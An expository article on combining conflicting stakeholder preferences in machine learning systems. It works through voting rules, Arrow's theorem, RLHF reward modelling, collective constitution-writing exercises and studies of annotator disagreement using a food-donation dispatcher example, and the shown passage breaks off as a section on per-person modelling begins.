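# Combining stakeholders' conflicting preferences into one decision rule for machine learning systems

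## What it means to combine preferences, and why no rule has every desirable property

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences over a set of options into one group choice, ranking or score, as an election does. Its mathematical study, social choice theory, goes back to eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda disagreed about how to count ranked votes. It took its modern form in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Machine learning developers now face the same problem when they fit language models and allocation software to the judgements of many people who disagree, because the finished system acts on one rule for all of them.

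A stakeholder is a person or group whose preferences the decision should take into account. The alternatives are the options being compared, such as policies, allocations or model responses. A preference profile lists every stakeholder's ranking of the alternatives. An aggregation rule takes a profile, or pairwise judgements drawn from it, and produces a group choice, ranking or score.

### From judgements to behaviour

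Developers first collect judgements, usually by asking people which of two alternatives they prefer. They then fit a statistical model to the answers, either one model per person or a single model for everybody's pooled answers. A group rule turns the fitted preferences into one decision or score, which the system acts on. With one model per person, the group rule is visible because developers have to specify how to count the predicted votes. With a pooled model, no such step appears in the code, so the rule is easy to overlook.

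The best-known pooled method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a language model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions. The language model produces two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator (a stakeholder who labels model outputs) marks the better one. From a large set of such marks the developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response one number. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

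$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73 per cent chance. The developers then adjust the system's policy, which is the probability that it produces each possible response, to make high-scoring responses more likely. They also apply a penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

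The formula has no term for who made the comparison. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard methods in effect treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That assumption is sometimes fair, as when annotators check whether a sum is right. Condorcet's jury theorem supports pooling their judgements in this case. If each annotator is independently right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 annotators is right about 98 per cent of the time. This gain depends on independence, because annotators who all copy a few opinion leaders are no more reliable than a handful of independent ones.

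When people want different things, there is no shared truth for the average of their judgements to approach, but the fitted score still resolves the conflict one way or another. Halpern and colleagues conclude that reward modelling then becomes a form of preference aggregation. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) calls it a rather opaque or flawed form. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) separates two tasks that training performs together: generalising from the collected judgements to new outputs, and deciding how to combine conflicting judgements. It finds that research on RLHF has dealt almost exclusively with generalising.

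### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a dispatcher program assigns food donations to recipient organisations. Its policy can be to send each donation to the nearest recipient (a), the neediest (b), or the one that has waited longest (c). A hundred stakeholders rank the policies as follows.

| Stakeholders | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | a | b | c |
| 35 | b | c | a |
| 25 | c | a | b |

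When the policies are compared two at a time, the 40 and the 25 prefer a to b, so a beats b by 65 to 35. The 40 and the 35 prefer b to c, so b beats c by 75 to 25. The 35 and the 25 prefer c to a, so c beats a by 60 to 40. Each stakeholder's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other one head to head. Whichever policy the dispatcher follows, at least 60 of the 100 prefer one specific alternative to it.

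Under the Bradley–Terry formula, no three scores, one for each policy, can reproduce all three results. A 65 per cent preference for a over b corresponds to a lead of 0.62 points, and a 75 per cent preference for b over c to a lead of 1.10. The two leads add up to 1.72, which would mean that 85 per cent of stakeholders prefer a to c, but only 40 per cent do. The fitted scores must therefore misstate at least one result, and how the error is spread across the results determines which policy ranks first. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, b ranks first, because the fitted scores then put the policies in the same order as Borda's voting rule. Developers can therefore reproduce Borda's ranking without knowing the rule.

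### Four rules, applied to the same hundred people

Plurality counts first places only. Policy a has 40, b has 35 and c has 25, so a wins.

With three alternatives, Borda's rule gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. Policy a gets 80 points from the 40 people who rank it first and 25 from the 25 who rank it second, for a total of 105. Policy b gets 70 from the 35 who rank it first and 40 from the 40 who rank it second, for a total of 110. Policy c gets 85. So b wins, although 65 people prefer a to it. Adding up each alternative's votes across its head-to-head contests gives the same totals (b gets 35 votes against a and 75 against c), so a Borda score is equivalent to the average share of comparisons that an alternative wins.

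The Copeland rule counts contests won and disregards the margins. Each policy wins one and loses one, so all three tie.

The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the stakeholders' pairwise preferences. With a hundred people and three pairs, there are 300 preferences. The ranking a, b, c agrees with 180 of them (65 for a over b, 75 for b over c and 40 for a over c). The ranking b, c, a agrees with 170; b, a, c and c, a, b with 150 each; a, c, b with 130; and c, b, a with 120. The rule therefore picks a, b, c, which overrides the smallest of the three majorities, the 60 people who prefer c to a.

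So the dispatcher sends food to the nearest recipient or to the neediest, or does not know what to do, depending on a choice of method that may never have come up at a meeting. This disagreement is not peculiar to these numbers. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters on which three established methods produce three different winners: Borda's rule, a runoff that repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, and a method that discards the narrowest majority in a cycle. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* treats the choice of method as a value judgement, and the dispatcher example supports that view. Only 25 people put b last, against 35 for a and 40 for c, and Borda's rule favours such broadly tolerable options. Halpern and colleagues note the standing complaint that the rule favours bland alternatives over distinctive ones with both strong supporters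 and strong opponents.

### Properties a rule might have

Arrow asked which properties a rule should have, instead of arguing over particular rules. Social choice theorists call a required property an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow regarded his own conditions as value judgements, although the word "axiom" suggests something self-evident. In some cases, a sensible person would drop one of them.

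Anonymity requires a rule to treat all stakeholders alike. If two stakeholders exchange rankings, the result stays the same, so only the counts 40, 35 and 25 matter. A charity that gives its largest donor ten votes violates this axiom. Neutrality requires a rule to treat all alternatives alike. If two policies exchange names in every ranking, they also change places in the result. Requiring a two-thirds majority to depart from current practice violates neutrality, sometimes for good reason, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. Anonymity and neutrality together make ties unavoidable. If 50 people prefer a to b and 50 prefer b to a, no rule that satisfies both axioms can rank one policy above the other.

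Combining preferences becomes difficult when there are three or more alternatives. For two, Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, shows that majority rule is the only rule that handles every possible set of votes, satisfies anonymity and neutrality, and responds positively to extra support (a vote that moves towards an alternative never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favour).

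Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, is the axiom that if everyone prefers one alternative to another, the preferred one must rank higher. Plurality violates this axiom. If all 100 stakeholders rank a first, b second and c third, then b and c tie with no first-place votes, even though everyone prefers b to c. Dai and Fleisig adapt the axiom to reward models by adding a margin. If every member of the population values one output above another by more than some amount ε, the reward model must also score that output higher by more than ε.

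The Condorcet principle requires a rule to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the whole majority ranking whenever the majority preferences form one. Copeland and Kemeny satisfy both. When the majority preferences rank m alternatives, the top one wins m − 1 pairwise contests, the next wins m − 2, and so on, so Copeland returns the same ranking. Kemeny also returns it, because a ranking that sides with the majority on every pair has the fewest possible pairwise disagreements with voters. Dai and Fleisig restate the Condorcet principle using the average strength of preference in the population. This is a different condition, because ten people who care a great deal can outweigh ninety who care slightly.

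Borda's rule fails the Condorcet principle, and so does every other rule that awards points by position, according to Shah's lecture slides for a computer science course at Toronto. Endriss (2017), in *Voting Rules*, gives a seven-voter example: three rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, one ranks B, A, C and one ranks C, A, B. A beats each rival by 4 to 3, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But A and B have three first places each, and B has three second places to A's two, so any rule that awards fewer points at each step down the ranking elects B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Peter Fishburn generalised this result in 1974. With ten alternatives, for example, there is a set of rankings for which every points rule places at least eight of them above the Condorcet winner.

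Whether that counts against Borda is still in dispute. The mathematician Donald Saari argues that a set of voters spread evenly round a cycle (equal numbers for A, B, C, for B, C, A and for C, A, B) is balanced, so their votes should cancel out. In an 81-voter example of Condorcet's own, A beats B by 41 to 40. Removing the balanced groups leaves 48 voters, of whom 28 rank B first and 20 rank A first, and B is also the Borda winner of the full 81. The argument is a good one, but removing balanced groups does not always make Borda agree with the Condorcet principle. In the dispatcher example, removing 25 voters of each type leaves 15 who rank a, b, c and 10 who rank b, c, a. The Condorcet winner is now a, by 15 to 10, but Borda still puts b ahead by 35 points to 30. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have proved that no rule satisfying the Condorcet principle can let balanced groups cancel in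 Saari's way. One therefore has to decide whether a balanced group's votes give no information or give information about each pair of options.

The last axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ordering of two alternatives may depend only on how each stakeholder orders those two. Suppose the charity withdraws policy c. Borda now gives a 65 points and b 35, so a wins, whereas b won by 110 to 105 with c on the list. Strictly speaking, though, the axiom compares two profiles over the same alternatives, not the results before and after a withdrawal. Arrow himself seems to have blurred this distinction when he illustrated the axiom with a candidate who dies after polling. A proper test therefore keeps c on the list and has everyone rank it last. The 65 who prefer a to b now rank a, b, c and the 35 others rank b, a, c, so the Borda totals are 165 for a and 135 for b. Borda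 violates the axiom because the group's ordering of a and b has reversed even though no stakeholder's has.

Much smaller shifts can change the result. Under the Borda count, if six of the 35 people who rank b, c, a swap their lower two policies, a gains six points and beats b by 111 to 110. If instead six of the 40 people who rank a, b, c move c from the bottom to the top, plurality gives b 35 votes, a 34 and c 31, so b overtakes a. The same change makes b, c, a Kemeny's best ranking, with 170 agreements against 168 for a, b, c. Changing Copeland's result takes eleven people from the b, c, a group. If they swap c and a, then a beats c by 51 to 49 and wins outright, where before it tied with b. In all these cases, 65 people still prefer a to b and 35 prefer b to a.

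| Rule | Anonymity and neutrality | Unanimity | Condorcet principle | Pairwise majority consistency | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Borda | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Copeland | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kemeny (returning all tied rankings) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Arrow's theorem

The column of noes at the right of the table is no accident of the four rules chosen. Arrow considered any procedure that takes a profile, in which individual rankings may contain ties, and returns a group preference. He imposed five conditions:

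- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every logically possible profile.
- Ordering: the group preference is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as defined above.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group preference follows at every profile, whatever everybody else wants.

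The theorem: if there are more than two alternatives and a finite number of people, at least two, no procedure satisfies all five.

A three-person example shows how the conditions conflict when the rule must satisfy anonymity and neutrality. Suppose the three people rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Under independence, the rule can use only the split on each pair to rank that pair, and anonymity and neutrality require it to treat these three identical splits the same way. If the larger side always wins, the group preference is a cycle, and if the smaller side always wins, it is the same cycle reversed. The rule must therefore call every two-to-one split a tie. But if the same people rank the options a, b, c; c, a, b; and a, c, b, they split two to one on a and c and on c and b. The rule ties both pairs,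 so it must also tie a with b. All three people prefer a to b, so this tie violates unanimity. Arrow proved that the conditions still conflict when anonymity and neutrality are replaced by the much weaker assumption that nobody is a dictator.

Arrow's theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every profile, but it does not imply that every profile causes trouble. Pairwise majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except ordering, and when 65 of 100 stakeholders share one ranking, it returns that ranking. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem as proof that government by the will of the people is incoherent, while Amartya Sen took it to show that rankings alone carry too little information for a good social decision. Asking for a single winner instead of a full ranking does not avoid the problem, because a closely related theorem covers that case, as Conitzer and colleagues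 mention.

A reward model gives every output one number, so it always produces an ordering, even when the annotators' majority preferences form a cycle. If it must also respect unanimity, have no dictator, and work for any preferences annotators might hold, it cannot satisfy independence, and the difference between two responses' scores will depend on which other responses were in the comparison data. Dai and Fleisig rightly caution against applying voting theorems directly to this setting. Voters in an election rank a short, fixed list, whereas each annotator sees a tiny part of an unlimited set of responses, and the fitted model must score responses that nobody has judged. Still, if no rule can meet these conditions when everyone's full ranking is known, none can when most of the rankings are missing.

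### Ways round the theorem

No rule can satisfy all five conditions, so anyone who aggregates preferences has to give up or change something. Some concessions don't produce a useful rule. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if the ordering condition is relaxed slightly, so that strict group preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, the only rules left are oligarchies, in which each member of some fixed set of people can veto any group preference.

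Restricting the preferences is more promising. Preferences are single-peaked when the alternatives lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each person likes an alternative less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority preferences never cycle and the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. The preferences in the dispatcher example can't be single-peaked, because nobody would rank the middle policy on a line of three last, yet every policy is last for some group. If the 25 who rank c, a, b ranked c, b, a instead, preferences would be single-peaked along the line a, b, c, and b would beat a by 60 to 40 and c by 75 to 25. Some theorists think discussion can lead people to preferences that are single-peaked along a common line. Surveys of participants before and after organised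 deliberation are consistent with that, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice theory says further empirical work is needed. This seems unlikely to happen for open-ended text, because responses differ in accuracy, tone, length and politics all at once.

Collecting strengths of preference as well as rankings does not help by itself. Suppose each stakeholder rates the policies: the 40 give a, b, c the values 10, 2 and 0; the 35 give b, c, a the values 10, 5 and 0; the 25 give c, a, b the values 10, 4 and 0. The totals are 500 for a, 430 for b and 425 for c. If we double every rating from the 35, b wins with 780. When there is no way to compare one person's ratings with another's, the doubled ratings contain the same information as the originals, so a sum that changes its winner between them is meaningless. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds for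 numerical utilities of this kind. It no longer holds once people's gains and losses, or their levels of welfare, can be compared with one another, because a rule can then maximise the total or favour whoever is worst off. Anyone using such a rule has to defend the comparison, which Arrow thought had no meaning.

A rule can return probabilities instead of a fixed choice, in which case Arrow's conditions no longer apply as written. One such rule draws a stakeholder at random each time and follows that person's first choice, so a dispatcher could follow a for 40 per cent of donations, b for 35 per cent and c for 25 per cent. Maximal lotteries are constructed more carefully, using the head-to-head margins. Language models suit probabilistic rules because they already sample their responses from a distribution. Conitzer and colleagues also defend randomness on grounds of fairness, because giving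 the same answer to a controversial question every time will leave out considerations from one side.

Most practical rules, including all four above, give up independence. Conitzer and colleagues regard this as the general lesson for rules that work from rankings, since giving up other conditions instead leads to dictators, oligarchs or vetoes. How much the loss matters depends on why one wanted independence. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that in the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, were not irrelevant in any ordinary sense to the group's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore. Opinions about c may likewise be evidence of how strongly people favour b over a. Borda's rule uses them in roughly that way. It satisfies a weaker axiom, set out in Stanford's chapter, under which the choice between two alternatives may depend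 on both their order in each person's ranking and how many others that person places between them. The six people who tipped the Borda result from b to a changed that number from one to none.

The case for independence is that without it, the result depends on which other options are on the list, and so on whoever draws up the list. Dropping independence also gives stakeholders a chance to gain by misreporting their rankings, which is very hard to prevent, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Iain McLean, a historian of social choice, would keep the axiom for this reason, but by Arrow's theorem he would then have to give up one of the other four axioms.

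## Choosing whose judgements to collect and what to ask

Developers of language models never have the complete preference profile that voting rules start from. They usually choose whom to ask, and what to ask, before anyone thinks about how to combine the answers. Those choices limit which aggregation rules they can use.

### Who counts, and for how much

Conitzer and colleagues start by considering everyone the system will affect. Few projects can ask all of them, so a smaller group must represent them. Developers can draw a sample that matches the population, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. They can also let stakeholders elect representatives, or let each person delegate their vote to someone they trust, who may delegate it again. Small children and animals would need somebody to speak for them. In practice, many developers have hired annotators through crowdwork platforms such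 as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They can reweight such a sample if some groups are too small, but reweighting can't add a group that is missing altogether.

Supplying labels is also different from having a say. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) recount in *Power to the People?* that more than 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 167 countries checked pictures for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation presents weak or purely extractive involvement as real influence.

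After choosing whose judgements to collect, developers must decide how much weight to give each person. Unequal weights violate anonymity, though Conitzer and colleagues see possible reasons for them. Some evaluators have more experience, for instance, and some take their opinions from others.

Unequal weights are easier to miss when nobody chose them. A model fitted to pooled comparisons counts answers, so a person who gives 300 answers has ten times the influence of a person who gives 30. In the food-donation dispatcher example, the 40 stakeholders who rank a, b, c might each answer three times as many comparisons as each of the other 60, spread evenly over the three pairs. They would then count as 120 people against 60. In the pooled data, a would beat c by two to one, although 60 of the 100 stakeholders prefer c to a. The Condorcet cycle would disappear, and a reward model fitted to the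 pool would rank a first instead of b.

People who give the most feedback tend to share characteristics. Stanford's course materials, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a hypothetical AI assistant trained on conference reviews. A senior professor with a light teaching load writes 800 words per review, while a postdoc working 60-hour weeks writes 400. If the developers treat length as a sign of thoroughness and collect more reviews from the professor, the assistant learns the professor's style and becomes less helpful to the postdoc. The postdoc then uses it less and supplies even less data.

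One repair is to divide each answer's weight by the number of answers that person gave, which is possible only if the developers recorded who gave each answer. This reduces precision. If the 40 give 30 answers each and the other 60 give ten each, the 1,800 weighted answers are worth about 1,360 equally weighted ones by the standard formula for weighted samples. A second repair is to set a minimum quota for each group while collecting. This takes more questions to reach the same overall accuracy, but the estimates for small groups are then based on more data.

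### Outputs, policies or principles

Most annotators compare two outputs. This is easy, but it hides preferences about how outputs for different cases should relate to each other. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves this with a small example in which annotators decide who should get each of two goods, one good at a time. An egalitarian wants each of the two recipients to get one good and does not mind who gets which, so she cannot express her preference in either answer. Similarly, asking about one applicant at a time will not reveal that someone wants applicants who differ only in race or sex to be treated the same.

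The remedy is to ask about whole policies. This is feasible for the dispatcher, since people can say whether they would rather send every donation to the nearest recipient or rotate among recipients. But nobody can compare two language models this way, because that would require reviewing everything they might write. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that annotators can compare single texts but not whole systems, and that every method of inferring preferences between systems from preferences between texts relies on some assumption.

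Developers can also collect judgements about written principles. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model revises its responses and chooses the better of two according to a list of principles. Anthropic's researchers wrote the first list themselves and admitted that their approach was fairly ad hoc. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how, in 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to produce a list. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so a typical participant voted on only a few per cent of the statements.

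Polis groups voters by how they vote. The organisers favoured statements with support in every group, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' agreement rates. Suppose there are two groups, and one contains 80 per cent of the voters. A statement with 90 per cent agreement in that group and 40 per cent in the other has 80 per cent agreement overall, but it scores only 0.36. A statement with 70 per cent agreement in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although fewer voters agree with it. The aggregation rule therefore gave a small group far more influence than a simple count would have.

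The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias on a standard test. The organisers still had a good deal of control, since they screened participants for some familiarity with AI, removed duplicate and off-topic statements, and reworded the winning ones for training. A vote on principles also doesn't show what people want an AI to do when two principles they support conflict, such as protecting privacy and answering frankly.

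Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking respondents to rank actual responses and to justify each ranking by how well the responses satisfy principles on a fixed menu. Developers can then learn how to score a response on each principle and how to combine the scores.

In a later exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI returned to asking people about outputs. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked responses to prompts on contested subjects. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and drafted changes where the two conflicted. It adopted some and declined others. Birhane and colleagues quote an old objection to such arrangements, from Sherry Arnstein's writing on citizen participation. She argued that if power does not change hands, the people who hold it can claim to have considered every side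 while only some sides benefit.

### Rankings, choices and ratings

Conitzer and colleagues want a question format that people find natural, that reveals their values, and that developers can use in training. Free-text comments are natural and reveal values, but developers can't use them in training with current methods. The common formats differ mainly in how much information each answer gives.

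| Format | What one answer records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two | Which one the person picks | Whether they care, and how much |
| Choice with a "no preference" option | Also whether they care | How much they care |
| Graded choice ("slightly", "strongly") | Also a rough strength | Whether two people mean the same by "strongly" |
| Best of three | Two comparisons by one person | The order of the other two |
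| Ranking of four | Six comparisons by one person | Strength |
| Rating from 1 to 100 | Order and the size of the gaps | Whether two people use the scale alike |

Averaging ratings again raises the problem of comparing one person's numbers with another's and gives annotators a reason to exaggerate, although ratings seem the most informative kind of judgement to collect.

Collecting rankings allows more voting rules than collecting pairwise choices. Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries need only the pairwise totals, but plurality requires the first choice on each ballot. Suppose one person ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a. Every pairwise contest is a tie at one vote each. If the two people rank b, a, c and c, a, b instead, every contest is still a tie. But the first places go to a and c in the first case and to b and c in the second. The pairwise totals are therefore not enough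 to run a plurality vote or to eliminate the option with the fewest first places.

Developers often collect rankings and then lose this advantage by splitting each ranking into separate pairwise labels, as Halpern and colleagues note. Some also replace several people's labels on a pair with the majority's choice, which discards the information about how many people disagreed.

### Telling noise from disagreement

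When annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, they may want different things, or some of them may be answering more or less at random. To find out which, developers have to show the same pair to several people, and more than once to the same person. If people usually repeat their own answers but differ from one another, they want different things. This test requires a record of who gave each answer, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) observe in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that developers typically don't keep one.

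For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. Each rating links to a survey of the person who gave it. The researchers found that the ranking of the models depended on whom they sampled. But participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged the same responses, which makes it hard to separate differences in taste from differences in what people saw.

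Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta and academic researchers, has almost 200,000 comparisons by annotators in five countries, and ten or more people judged some of its prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who built it, found that the responses annotators usually see vary too little. In a survey of 15,000 people, preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. If both responses in a pair reflect the same values, annotators who hold different values can't express them. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write deliberately contrasting responses, and found that alignment methods learned people's differences better from those.

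Neither dataset was built mainly to measure how often people contradict themselves. The best evidence on that comes from moral questions about kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six questions in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their details. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, measuring how often each person gave their more common answer to a repeated question.

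People were about 99 per cent consistent on easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent consistent on the three controversial cases in the second study. In one controversial case, the first patient stood to gain ten years of life, supported an elderly dependent and had waited five years for a kidney, while the second stood to gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The answers split 53 to 47. Random answers would also split about evenly, but a person answering at random 20 times would give their more common answer only about 59 per cent of the time on average, and these participants averaged 86 per cent. Most of the split therefore reflects lasting differences between people, and a smaller part reflects inconsistency. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six repeated questions.

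Carelessness does not explain the inconsistency well. Participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, and when asked in a window to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They were less consistent when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients about equally. The Bradley–Terry model predicts roughly this pattern for one person, with more mixed answers when the options are closer in value. Inconsistency therefore partly measures how weakly a person prefers one option, and developers who filter it out as noise lose that information.

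*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design on a larger scale, analysing 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question, and did so more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers and tested it on answers not used in the fitting. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people for whom both were stable. For the unstable group, models trained on one session also generally became less accurate as time passed.

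Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' details in later sessions. They may have been tired, so that developers should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Both studies asked lay people about hypothetical patients over at most about two weeks, so they provide little evidence of how doctors would answer or how views shift over years.

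### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Developers who discard respondents' identities may know only that half of all answers favour response y over response y′. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether such a split reflects lasting differences between people or ties that a forced choice has hidden. A hundred indifferent people choosing at random would produce about the same split as two opposing camps of fifty with strong preferences. A "no preference" option would separate these two cases.

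In a group of 59 people who all follow the Bradley–Terry model, ten might choose response y over another with probability 0.99, and the other 49 with probability 0.4. If each person votes once, the expected number of votes for y is 9.9 + 19.6 = 29.5, exactly half of 59, so a reward model fitted to the pooled votes gives the two responses equal scores.

The average utilities are not equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person who chooses y with probability p has a utility difference between y and y′ of

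$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This comes to 4.60 for each of the ten and −0.41 for each of the 49. The average is

$$\frac{10 \times 4.595 - 49 \times 0.405}{59} \approx 0.44$$

in favour of y. Now reverse everyone's preferences, so that ten people choose y with probability 0.01 and 49 choose it with probability 0.6. The pooled rate is again exactly 50 per cent, but the average utility now favours y′ by 0.44. No amount of pooled data on this pair distinguishes the two populations.

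The cause is the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, which flattens near 0 and 1. If the ten enthusiasts in the first population became keener and chose y with probability 0.999, the average difference would nearly double, from 0.44 to 0.83, but the pooled rate would rise only from 50 to 50.15 per cent. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises for any response curve that is not a straight line. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that no method can learn from anonymous comparisons which alternative has the higher average utility if there are at least two alternatives and two types of user, and the chance of choosing an alternative varies continuously with its advantage.

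The figure of 0.44 also depends on treating consistency as strength of feeling. The ten may care strongly about y, or they may be careful people who always answer the same way. The kidney studies give some support to treating consistency as strength of feeling within one person's answers, but they do not show that this holds when comparing one person with another.

### One comparison per person, or two

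Ge and colleagues reach a more hopeful result under stronger assumptions. They describe each response by a list of numerical features, and each person by how much weight they put on each feature. They assume that everyone has the same total strength of preference, so a person who cares little about one feature must care more about others. They also assume that developers can construct a pair of responses that differ in any combination of features. With enough people, one comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Questions about other features provide the information that was missing in the 59-person example, which used only a single pair.

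One comparison per person is still not enough for anyone who cares how utility is spread. Compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are the same, but an egalitarian would choose the first. Ge and colleagues express this concern by subtracting a penalty from the average:

$$\text{average utility} - \alpha \times \text{standard deviation of utility}$$

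where α sets how much inequality matters. To calculate the penalty, developers need to know how widely people's utilities vary, and single comparisons cannot tell them.

For example, suppose half the people in one population want short responses, half want long ones, and nobody cares about tone. In another population, half want a warm tone, half want a cool one, and nobody cares about length. Both populations would split evenly over any pair of responses, but making responses shorter would sharply divide the first and leave the second indifferent.

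Suppose developers now ask each person two questions. The first offers a choice between a short, warm response and a long, cool one, and the second between a short, cool response and a long, warm one. Both populations still split evenly on each question. In the first population, everyone who picks the short response once picks it both times, while in the second, everyone picks it exactly once. Developers can see this difference only if they know which two answers came from the same person.

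Ge and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, and so to optimise any objective that depends on it. A single comparison is enough if people answer only when their preference is strong. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues for best-of-three questions, in a different model with different structural conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who favour ternary feedback because binary labels can mix different groups' preferences so that they cannot be recovered. These results show what is possible in principle, whereas real annotators see whatever pairs a language model produces. Ge and colleagues describe their own positive results as a theoretical ceiling.

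A second answer from the same person helps less without assumptions about features. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers by the same person to estimate how much people differ, and then correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average utility.

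Asking each person to judge the pair twice would not solve the problem in the 59-person example. The developers would learn that people differ, because 29.9 per cent would choose y both times, compared with 25 per cent if everyone were indifferent. But the reversed population would also give 29.9 per cent, and an average difference of zero would still satisfy the corrected formula. A third judgement would distinguish the two populations, because 21.8 per cent of the original population would choose y all three times, compared with 17.9 per cent of the reversed one.

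Asking every type of user about every pair of responses produces much more data, but DPO can't use most of it. Shirali and colleagues construct a version of DPO that reliably finds the policy with the best average utility, and it learns only from pairs on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, every direct method of this kind with the same guarantee must discard the pairs on which types disagree. If each type were independently and equally likely to choose either response, four types would agree on one pair in eight, and ten types on one pair in 512.

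In a test with the language model Llama-3-8B and three simulated annotator types, which preferred long, short and medium-length text, training on unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the true average from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. The simulated annotators answered each question repeatedly until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people. As an alternative, Shirali and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores. This uses all the answers, but it requires developers to have recorded each annotator's type and to train and store a model for every type.

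## Modelling each stakeholder separately and then holding a vote

If developers know who gave each answer, they can fit a preference model to each person instead of pooling the answers. They can then use each model to predict how that person would rank the options in a new case, and count the predicted rankings as votes. Kahng, Lee and colleagues call this approach virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019). It suits programs that repeatedly face the same kind of decision, when nobody has time to vote on each one.

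### From one person's answers to a group decision

Developers first describe every alternative with the same features. Suppose the food-donation dispatcher now chooses between individual recipients, and the features are distance from the donor, need on a scale of ten, and weeks since the last delivery. Three recipients could take a new donation: a pantry (2 km, need 3, one week), a shelter (8 km, need 9, two weeks) and a school (5 km, need 5, eight weeks).

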